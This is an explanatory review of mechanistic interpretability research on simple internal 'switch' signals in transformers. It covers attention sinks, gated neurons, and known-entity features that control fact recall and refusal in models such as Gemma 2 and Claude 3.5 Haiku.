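# Early switches in language models: simple internal signals that control larger computations

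## What a switch is and how researchers look for one

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, answers a question about a famous basketball player but declines one about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal inside the model that tracks whether a name is familiar and helps determine whether the model answers. The signal forms at the last piece of the name, before the model starts its reply. When the researchers added the "familiar" signal by hand, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown.

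In a switch, a simple signal allows or blocks a larger computation. Researchers have proposed switches for behaviours such as choosing the output language and refusing harmful requests. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of how language models compute and of the tools used to look inside them.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers* (26 in Gemma 2 2B). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

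The running vector at each position is called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its output to it. If h is the stream entering a layer, the attention part produces h′ = h + Attn(h), and the feed-forward part (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) produces h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this property central to this kind of analysis. It matters for switches because a signal written in layer 5 stays available to layer 20 unless a component in between cancels it.

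An *attention head* carries information between positions. At the current token, it forms a query, compares it with a key at each position so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and copies in a weighted mix of information from those positions. Because the weights must sum to one even when there is nothing useful to copy, many heads then put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt. Researchers call this token the attention sink.

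An *MLP neuron* works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. In many recent models, the formula also contains a "gate" matrix, so each neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, passes one through the nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives this formula. Every neuron in such a model has this gate, so its presence is not evidence of a switch.

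Models seem to represent many properties of a text as *directions* in the space of activations, the numbers a model computes on a given input. The dot product of the activations with a direction measures how strongly the property is present. A *feature* is one such direction with a meaning people can recognise. Features often don't correspond to single neurons, and the usual explanation is that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and list representations that no single direction describes well.

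The standard tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that learns to approximate each activation x as a sum, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, in which only a few of many thousands of coefficients are nonzero. Researchers found the familiar-name signal in Gemma with an SAE. But a general SAE feature can fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed part of its direction. In one example, a "starts with S" feature does not activate on the word "short". Retraining an SAE from a different random seed also often reproduces fewer than half of its features. So when a supposed detector misses a name, the SAE may have failed to capture a signal that is intact in the model.

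### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, it might use the residual stream at layer 9 to predict whether a name is famous. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it, since activations can hold results of earlier processing that no later component reads.

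Researchers intervene on a model's activations to find out which signals it uses. *Steering* adds a direction d to the residual stream, x → x + αd. The size of α deserves more attention than it usually gets. Ferrando and colleagues used values roughly twice the length of the residual stream vector. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, instead measured how far their signal moves between two natural prompts and added that much. An effect at this natural size is better evidence about what the model does unaided, because a very large addition may produce activations that no ordinary input would.

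*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by fixing its output at the average over a set of prompts. *Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. It works best with prompts that match token for token except in one short span. The result is a fraction:

(patched score − original score) / (donor score − original score)

A value of 0 means the activation carries none of the difference between the two prompts, and 1 means it carries all of it. Each of these methods needs a control, such as random heads from the same layers or a random direction of the same length, because a large enough disturbance anywhere in the model will change the output somewhat.

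### Detector, gate and gated computation

A *detector* is the part of a model that computes a simple signal about the input. That signal sets the *gate*, a component that either lets a larger, later computation (the *gated computation*) affect the output or blocks it. The detector and gate together make a *switch*. In the basketball case, the detector detects whether the player's name is familiar, and the gated computation is the recall of facts about the player. One candidate for the gate is the amount of attention that later heads give to the name.

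Published papers use the word "gate" more loosely. Some use it for the signal itself, others for a single attention head or an SAE feature, so two papers that each report a gate may be describing different parts.

### Four tests for a claimed switch

A claimed switch should pass four tests:

1. The signal is readable before the gated computation happens.
2. The signal carries little of the content of that computation.
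3. Setting the signal in either direction changes behaviour.
4. The change passes through the gated computation and does not go straight to the output.

The criteria for a switch are stricter than the usual causal criteria for a feature. Barez and colleagues ask whether removing the feature removes the behaviour (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether its effects match its supposed meaning (specificity). A feature could meet all three criteria and still be an ordinary step in a calculation rather than a switch.

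The study by Gao and Gao is a useful test case. Their prompts list short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after complaints, and end with an unlabeled sentence. In Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, about ninety upper-layer heads look up the labels of similar sentences and copy them to the end of the prompt. This lookup depends on repetition, and the model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six.

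Researchers can tell whether any label has repeated by reading one direction at the end of the prompt. At layer 23, the value along this direction was positive for prompts with repeated labels and negative for matched prompts without them in every held-out case, with typical values of +18 and −21. Part of the signal originates in sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 that attend from a label to earlier copies of it. Ablating these heads brought the value from +18.3 to −0.3, while ablating sixteen random heads moved it by at most 0.7. This drop accounts for about half of the separation between the two kinds of prompt, and Gao and Gao write that they do not know where the other half comes from. The signal also forms closer to the lookup than "early detector" suggests, since heads in layers 20 to 23 assemble it at the end of the prompt and the lookup heads begin at about layer 21.

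The signal meets the content requirement well. It is perpendicular to the direction that encodes which class a sentence belongs to, so it marks that there is something to copy but not which label is right. This requirement separates a switch from an intermediate result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas become active before the model answers "Austin", and replacing them with California features changes the answer to "Sacramento". The Texas features form early enough to affect the later steps, and researchers can set them, but they don't count as a switch because they hold half of the answer's content.

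Setting a signal both ways gives stronger evidence than only turning it off. Any intervention that damages recall will make a model answer fewer questions correctly, so pushing a signal towards "off" and seeing the behaviour disappear proves little. An intervention is much less likely to restore a behaviour by accident. When Gao and Gao added the repeat signal at its natural strength to prompts without repeats, attention moved off the sink. In three of the lookup heads, the ratio of attention on the sink to attention on a matching label fell by factors of about 6, 26 and 38, while random directions changed it by a factor of 1.2 at most. The signal also strengthened the heads' preference for matching over non-matching labels by a factor of about 1.5, so it has some influence on the lookup itself. The evidence from turning the signal off is less consistent. Ablating the sixteen repeat detectors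 moved one head's attention back towards the sink, from 0.21 to 0.40, but left two others unchanged.

The direction that best detects a property can differ from the one that changes the corresponding behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.12 between two such directions, which puts them about 83 degrees apart. A probe's direction may therefore fail to steer the model even when the model contains a switch.

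A signal may still affect the output without going through the computation it is thought to control. For example, steering with a direction that simply raises the score of the words "I apologize" would produce refusals without involving the recall of facts. To rule this out, researchers change the signal while freezing the suspected gated computation at its original values, and check whether the effect survives. Gao and Gao call this a hold. They applied it to a neighbouring signal, a code that two heads write for the class of the final sentence. Patching in that code from a prompt with a sentence of the other class moved the answer by 0.53 nats (units of natural logarithm; 0.53 is a factor of 1.7 in the odds between the two labels). With the attention queries of layers 24 to 35 frozen, the effect fell to 0.04 nats, so about 93% of it had gone through those layers' attention.

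A component that acts only indirectly is easy to overlook. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a study of circuits behind trained policies, describes a gate head in layer 17 whose direct contribution to the output was below 1% over 120 prompts, but knocking it out shrank the contributions of later heads. A search that ranks components by their direct contribution would have discarded it.

### Cheap, expensive and early

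An ordinary transformer, which engineers call dense, runs every layer on every token whatever the detector finds, so a switch inside it saves no computation. Heads that a gate has turned towards the sink still perform all their multiplications, even though they return nothing useful. Two other designs do save arithmetic. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) responds to this uniform use of computation by training models in which some tokens skip layers, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) adds a learned exit that ends a repeated computation early.

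A switch can help a dense model by reducing interference. All components write into the same stream, along directions that overlap a little, so an unneeded computation adds noise and can cause a wrong answer. The label lookup, for example, is unneeded in most text, which contains no list of labelled examples, and a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. In a dense model, an "expensive" computation is therefore one that occupies many components or does harm when its result gets through in the wrong place.

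Reading a direction takes one multiplication per dimension of the residual stream. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 of these dimensions, with 2,024,517,888 parameters outside the embedding table and 590,118,912 inside it. The model also uses the embedding table to score the next token, so a full pass multiplies by nearly all of these 2.61 billion weights once per token. Reading the direction takes about one multiplication for every 1.1 million in the full pass. Counting an addition with each multiplication, as *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) does, doubles both figures but doesn't change the ratio. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between attention queries and keys, which grow with the length of the prompt and would make the fraction even smaller.

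In Gemma 2 2B, forming the familiar-name signal takes at most about 300,000 times as many multiplications as reading it. The familiar-name features separate known from unknown names best from around layer 9, and nine layers with an average of 78 million weights each perform about 700 million multiplications. This total is an upper bound because the same layers also do a great deal of other work on the name and would run in any case.

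"Early" is also relative. A signal counts as early if it forms before the step it controls, however far up the network that is. Layer 9 of 26 is early by most standards, but the repeat signal in Qwen starts in the lowest layers and is complete only about two thirds of the way up. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model has to report whether researchers have planted a concept in its activations. The features that maintain its default "No" are at layer 45 and take input from layers 38 and 39. A signal can also be early in token position. For example, a signal at the last token of a name is available to attention heads at every later position in the question, including the one where the answer begins.

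## How one signal can turn another computation on or off

A switch needs a step where the effect of one number depends on another. Every component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, but addition alone can't create this dependence. If a score were the sum of a signal and a recalled fact, changing the signal would change the score by the same amount whatever the fact was. Transformers have three main steps that can make a switch: the nonlinear function in an MLP neuron, the multiplication in newer neurons, and the weighting of positions in an attention head.

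### A shifted threshold

A single neuron can act as a gate if the detector's signal helps it over a threshold:

output = ReLU(match + switch − threshold)

The neuron adds "match", which measures how well the text fits its pattern, to "switch", which is the detector's signal, and then subtracts a threshold. ReLU leaves a positive result unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. If the match is 3 and the threshold is 4, a switch of 0 gives 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, so the output is 0. A switch of 2 gives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the output is 1. A weak accidental match of 1 gives 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so the output stays at 0 even with the switch on. In these examples the neuron acts as an AND, because it needs both a strong enough match and the switch to produce a positive output.

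The AND is imperfect, though, because a value of 5 for either the match or the switch clears the threshold on its own. The gate works only while both values stay in their usual ranges, which is another reason to distrust steering with very large additions.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports many neurons with high thresholds in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The study compared versions of the model trained from different random starting points and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other versions that responded to the same text. Those neurons typically had a large negative bias, which acts as the threshold, so they stayed inactive on most text and occasionally fired strongly. But the most common type simply detects one particular word or part of a word. A gate that a separate signal switches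 on needs a high threshold, but a high threshold does not show that such a signal exists.

### Multiplication

The gated neurons in many recent models, called gated linear units, compute

output = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × d

Here x is the normalised residual stream, g and u are the two directions the neuron reads, and d is the vector it writes. SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to 0 when t is large and negative. Suppose the content projection u · x is 2. If the gate projection g · x is 3, SiLU(3) = 2.86 and the neuron writes 5.7 times d. If the gate projection is −3, SiLU(−3) = −0.14 and the neuron writes only −0.28 times d. With the gate projection at 3 and the content projection at −2, the neuron writes −5.7 times d, so an open gate preserves the content's sign as well as its size.

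*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the design to work by Dauphin and colleagues (2017) and Shazeer (2020) and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

A switch requires one of the two projections to carry a condition and the other to carry content, but both could instead detect the same thing. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the three weight vectors (gate g, up u and down d) of every MLP neuron in 12 models. In most neurons, g and u were nearly perpendicular. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half did. More than 80% of these were called conditional enrichment neurons, in which u and d point the same way and g is perpendicular to both. Such a neuron might strengthen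 the prediction "review", but only where the text calls for a verb.

That geometry suits a switch, but the case studies provide less support for one. Two perpendicular vectors can both resemble a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model, that promotes the word "well" when both projections indicate that "well" is already a likely continuation, such as after "Oh". This double checking, as they call it, makes the neuron a stricter detector, but neither projection controls the other in any interesting sense. The case studies cover hand-picked neurons from the last layers, and the classification uses only weights, so we don't know how many conditional enrichment neurons work as gates.

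### Attention and the resting position

A detector can also control how much later positions read from a token. An attention head converts its scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight on token j = exp(scoreⱼ) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far)

Suppose a name has an attention score of 4 and a resting position, such as the first token of the prompt, has a score of 2. The name gets a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + e²) = 0.88. If a detector lowers the name's score by 4, its weight drops to 0.12, and the signal the head copies from the name falls to about a seventh of its former strength.

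The signal can act at the name token, where it changes the key and so affects every later position that attends to the name. It can also act at the current token, where it changes the query, for example by raising the score of the resting position from 2 to 6. Changing the query gives the same attention weights but affects only the current position.

This gate works only if the resting position has almost nothing to copy. In one medium-sized GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's output from the first token was 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. When the resting output is close to zero, as Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show, the head's output becomes

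(1 − weight on the resting position) × (weighted average over the other tokens)

The factor in front scales the head's output up or down, and it depends partly on how many other tokens there are. A hundred irrelevant tokens with a score of 0 would together get 93% of the attention weight, leaving only 7% for a resting position with a score of 2. To stay closed in a long text, a head must assign the resting position a much higher score than any other token.

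*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains that the first token gets a high attention score because its key, though short, points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Wider heads have more room for this alignment. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that attention sinks grew steadily stronger as head width increased from 8 to 128 dimensions.

### Neurons and heads that use this gate

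The first clear examples date from 2024, when Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that turn attention heads off. For each neuron and head, they passed the neuron's output direction through the head's query matrix and took the dot product with the first token's key. A positive score predicts that the neuron turns the head off by pushing its attention towards the first token. They then tested the top-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 by deleting the neuron's contribution from that head's input and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The head's attention to the first token fell and its output grew. The experiment isolates the neuron's effect on the head well, but it does not show whether that effect changes the model's behaviour.

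In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters with three "trigger" characters. The character after a trigger was a copy of the one before it. Every other character followed ordinary letter-pair statistics. The attention head learned to do the copying at triggers. At all other characters, it was inactive and attended to the first token. Removing the head ruined the copying but did not affect the letter-pair predictions.

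They found a similar head in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta. Head 25 in layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub but attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting the code but hardly changed its predictions on Wikipedia. Some heads seem to do little on any text, and Fu and colleagues cite work in which zeroing more than 25% of a model's heads preserved its accuracy. A head that is inactive on one prompt may therefore be inactive on all of them, so showing that something switches it on requires another kind of text on which it affects the model's predictions.

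Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force an attention head to put nearly all its weight on the first token when it should output nothing. The task in the proof is to output the average of the preceding tokens at one trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the head kept a fixed share of its weight on ordinary tokens at some other position, it would have to copy almost nothing from them to output zero there, and would then have nothing to average at the trigger. As the error approaches zero, the weight on the first token must therefore approach 1 at every position without a trigger. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that some layer behaves this way at some position. A version of attention whose weights need not sum to one can solve the task without this behavior.

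The task resembles the behaviour of a head in Gemma 7B studied by Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* The head becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. But Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks have the broader purpose of keeping token vectors from blending together as successive layers average them, a purpose that does not require a detector.

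Attention weights alone can also mislead. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models that looked alike in attention maps. Some had values less than a fifth of the normal size, so attending to them effectively did nothing. Others had values of ordinary size and broadcast the same vector to every position. For the same reason, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses values and head outputs, as well as attention weights, to measure inactivity in language models.

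### Attention with a built-in gate

If heads use the first token as a makeshift gate, giving them a real one should make the habit disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, ran what amounts to this experiment. They multiplied each head's output Y by a learned gate:

Y′ = Y × σ(x · W), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A gate score of 2 lets through 0.88 of the output and a score of −2 lets through 0.12, the same fractions as in the example with the name. The researchers compared more than 30 variants, mainly in models with 15 billion parameters that use about 2.5 billion of them for each token. The table shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

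| Gate on the head's output | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each output dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Gate shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

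The attention sink nearly disappears when each head has its own gate that depends on the current token and can close. If any one of these properties is missing, most of the sink remains. This is good evidence that attention to the first token was serving as a gate.

The improvement in perplexity is weaker evidence of switching. Normalising each head's output, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847 and achieved about two thirds of the best gate's improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra nonlinearity, which is separate from switching.

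According to Fu and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 now use explicit gates like this, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 add a learned number to the softmax denominator, which acts as an extra position with a value of exactly zero where attention can rest. A model with a built-in gate still has to learn to close it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that adding a gate to small, briefly trained models reduced average sink attention only from 0.316 to 0.261. Without the gate, the average ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 depending on the random seed, so the drop could easily be noise.

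### A default that evidence turns off

A pathway can also be on from the start, until contrary evidence subtracts from it:

output = ReLU(default − evidence)

If a circuit's default output is 3, the output stays at 3 with no evidence, falls to 2 with evidence of 1, and is zero with evidence of 4. The arithmetic is the same as the threshold neuron's, with the signs changed, and attention or multiplication could have the same effect. A default circuit runs when the detector finds nothing, whereas the apostrophe head in Gemma does nothing by default. The default "no" in the study of planted concepts is a proposed example of a default circuit.

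Subtraction is common in language models, but much of it probably isn't this kind of gate. Gurnee and colleagues found many suppression neurons near the end of GPT-2. Each lowers the scores of a set of related tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis. These neurons fire more often when the next token is in the set, so they seem to reduce the model's confidence in a plausible prediction rather than rule out a wrong one. They also act directly on the token scores, with no larger computation in between.

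A later layer may oppose an earlier one without responding to its content. In several model families, a layer's output points partly against the previous layer's output, and earlier researchers had proposed that the later layer cancels outputs that would make predictions worse. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested this by replacing the earlier layer's output with other vectors of the same length. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, 55% to 70% of it would remain if the later layer damped the earlier layer's output only as much as it damps a random direction. The later layer also opposed outputs that improved the model's predictions about as much as outputs that made them worse.

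Most of the opposition comes from gated neurons that are supposedly closed. SiLU gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, as low as −0.278, so a closed neuron still passes a small reversed copy of its input. Setting these leaks to zero in one MLP moved the cosine between successive layers' outputs from about −0.2 to about 0 in both reported cases. When a later layer cancels a signal, it is therefore worth checking whether it would cancel a random vector almost as strongly.

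### What an experimenter should see

One way to tell these gates apart is to greatly increase the switch signal on a prompt that lacks the content the computation uses. A threshold neuron will eventually fire anyway, but a multiplicative neuron whose content projection is 0 will write nothing, however far its gate opens. At moderate strengths, a threshold neuron doesn't respond until the sum of its inputs crosses the threshold, and then its output rises linearly.

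A position's attention weight follows an S-shaped curve as its score rises. If the name scores 4 and the resting position scores 2, lowering the name's score by 4 reduces its weight from 0.88 to 0.12, but raising it by 4 only increases the weight to 0.998. The signal will therefore seem to work in only one direction on a prompt where the gate is already open. Testing both directions requires some prompts that start with the gate closed. If attention is the gate, freezing the attention weights should remove most of the signal's effect.

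A default circuit is easy to miss because its detector is inactive on ordinary prompts. Ablating the detector on those prompts changes nothing, and a search for active components won't find it. The detector's role is easier to see on prompts where the default behaviour disappears, since ablating it there should bring the behaviour back.

In all of these designs, a gate can strongly affect the output while contributing almost nothing to it directly, as the layer-17 gate head in *How Alignment Routes* does. Suppose an attention head reads facts at a name and would add 5 to the right answer's score if all its attention were on that name. A neuron that writes only along a direction read by the head's query matrix contributes 0 to the score directly. But if the neuron lowers the head's attention weight on the name from 0.88 to 0.12, the right answer's score falls by 3.8, from 4.4 to 0.6. A ranking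 by direct contribution would attribute the whole drop to the head.

Something similar can happen in the last layer, where no attention head remains to be controlled. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron there with unusually large weights and almost no direct effect on the token scores. It acts through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its spread. The neuron writes a large vector in a direction that barely affects the scores, which increases the spread and so shrinks every score. When the researchers raised the neuron's activation, the model's predictions became less certain, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

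The resting position is the most extreme case. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that zeroing the value at a do-nothing sink had little effect, but preventing heads from attending to it disrupted the model. Attention weights must sum to one, so the blocked attention goes to other tokens, and the heads copy information from them. Language models can depend on the first token in the same way. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that removing this token can badly degrade a model trained with it, even though some of the heads that rest there are expendable.

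## Known-entity detectors and the recall of facts

A model has to retrieve a fact to answer "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", but it should decline to answer the same question about an unknown person. A signal for whether the name is familiar could separate the two cases, and researchers have proposed two ways such a signal could act. In one, later attention heads attend less to an unfamiliar name. In the other, the model refuses by default, and a familiar name suppresses the refusal.

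### How a model recalls a fact

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work on how a model completes a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers build a representation of Obama at the tokens of his name, including many of his attributes. Attention heads in the middle layers carry this information to the end of the prompt. Upper layers then pick out the attribute the sentence calls for, and the model outputs "Honolulu".

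Most names span several tokens, and "Jordan" alone could be a country, a river or a person. The model first has the whole name available at its last token, so early attention heads gather the earlier pieces there. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) reports that five models did fairly well at grouping mentions of the same entity and separating mentions of different ones, scoring 0.66 to 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall. Much of the information about which entity was mentioned was held in a small number of dimensions in the early layers.

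Ferrando and colleagues found the same general circuit in Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B. Two of the heads that fetch attributes in the 2B model are L18H5 (head 5 in layer 18) and L20H3. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", while L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both promote words related to reggae and Jamaica. But L18H5 also promotes "Niagara" for Leonard and "Volkswagen" for the German town of Detmold, so these heads seem to fetch a range of loosely associated words rather than one answer.

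This fetching is the computation that the proposed switch controls. The early layers also contribute to recall by building up the name's representation, but this happens too early for a familiarity signal in the middle layers to control.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted the Gemma models for their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. These labels measure what the model can recall rather than how famous an entity is. They are imprecise, since a model can guess a country correctly or know a film but miss the attributes tested.

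The researchers then ran a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score:

score for "known" = (share of known names where the feature is active) − (share of unknown names where it is active)

A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown names would have a "known" score of 0.75 (0.80 − 0.05). The "unknown" score reverses the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off.

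A feature could score well on players simply because it detects famous athletes. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature with the highest minimum. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The most general features were in the middle layers, and features in earlier layers were weaker and more specialised.

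The chosen "unknown" feature is active on altered names such as "Michael Joordan", the film title "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song title "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features only track how predictable a token is, which could also explain these examples, since the last word of a famous title is easy to predict and a misspelling is not. On ordinary web text, they found correlations with token probability of 0.067 for the "known" feature and 0.000 for the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, which they call negligible.

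The "known" feature's correlation of 0.067 is less reassuring than it looks, because the feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, which limits how large the correlation can be. If the feature were simply on or off, this correlation would mean that the tokens where it is on are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than average. The "unknown" feature does better on this check, although the researchers noticed somewhat lower token probabilities where such features were active.

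Another check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, so the models should have no information about them. The table shows how often each feature was active on the titles.

| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| "Unknown" | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference has the right sign in all three models, but the "unknown" feature missed almost half the songs in both Gemma models. Some titles may match phrases or older songs in the training data. The sparse autoencoder may also have split the signal among several features.

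### Steering the chat model

Google trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, then added them to the chat model's activations on 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the features at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message, with a strength of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

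Adding the "unknown" feature produced refusals almost every time for all four entity types, while adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. Damage to recall could also increase refusals, though damage alone would not necessarily produce a polite refusal.

A removal experiment gives better evidence that the unsteered model uses the signal. The researchers edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that nothing could write along the "unknown" direction. For a direction d of length 1, written as a row vector, the edit is

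W′ = W − W dᵀ d

Refusals fell sharply. This experiment doesn't depend on choosing a large steering strength, but deleting a direction throughout the model also removes any other effects it has.

One example shows how much the steering strength matters. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered "Berlin, Germany", although he counts as unknown to it. At a strength of 200, somewhat less than the length of the stream, it replied that it had no access to such personal details. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a stray word fragment. So refusal can appear well below the strength used in the main test, and increasing the strength doesn't always produce more refusal.

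The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the "known" feature did not reduce refusals at all.

Features found in the base model also work in the chat model, which suggests that post-training connected refusal to a familiarity signal that was already there. Even without refusing, the base model could use this signal to predict text, for example by spreading probability over more possible next words after an unfamiliar name.

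The signal also has some influence on what the model says about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. Adding the "unknown" feature to known names lowered the score of "yes" relative to "no", and adding the "known" feature to unknown names raised it slightly. Without steering, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so its self-reports were inaccurate despite a readable internal signal of unfamiliarity.

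### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The attention heads L18H5 and L20H3 attend more to a name when the model knows the entity. To test whether the familiarity features cause this difference, Ferrando and colleagues steered with them at the last token of the name. The "unknown" feature reduced the heads' attention even to known names, and the "known" feature increased it. Steering at the name changes its key, so attention acts as the gate here.

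Using 100 prompts, the researchers also averaged the change in attention over the later heads and compared it with the effect of ten random features. They steered the Gemma models at a strength of 100, about a fifth of the strength in the refusal test. The "known" feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models and more than seven of them in Llama. The "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature that was second-best at detecting unknown names lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random features.

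Lower attention can explain why a model fails to retrieve facts about a name, but not why it then refuses to answer. The model could instead guess, as base models usually do, so some other mechanism must turn unfamiliarity into a refusal.

### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this missing step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

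The researchers traced the refusal with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build it, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with a set of 30 million more interpretable features. The graphs suggest the following sequence:

1. Features that are active on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
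2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The "can't answer" features promote "I apologize". Sports-related features promote the name of a sport at the same time, but the refusal wins.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "Basketball".

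Refusal is thus active by default, and a familiar name turns it off. Lindsey and colleagues report seeing several circuits that are active by default in certain contexts. Their two examples are the link from assistant conversations to "can't answer" and the link from any name to "unknown name". Both come from this one circuit, so they don't show that the design is common.

The researchers then changed the features in the original model. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". The model's behaviour therefore changed in both directions, although an answer like "Underspecified" is very different from the full apology it gives to the Batkin question.

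Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was apparently not enough to cause a refusal, although it should have been if an unfamiliar name were the main trigger. The features for Jordan may have kept suppressing "can't answer" through another path. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' natural activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found "only a part of the story".

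Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are the successes. The graphs also take the attention pattern on each prompt as given. They can't show whether a familiar name changes how strongly later heads attend to it, so they aren't evidence for or against the attention gate in Gemma.

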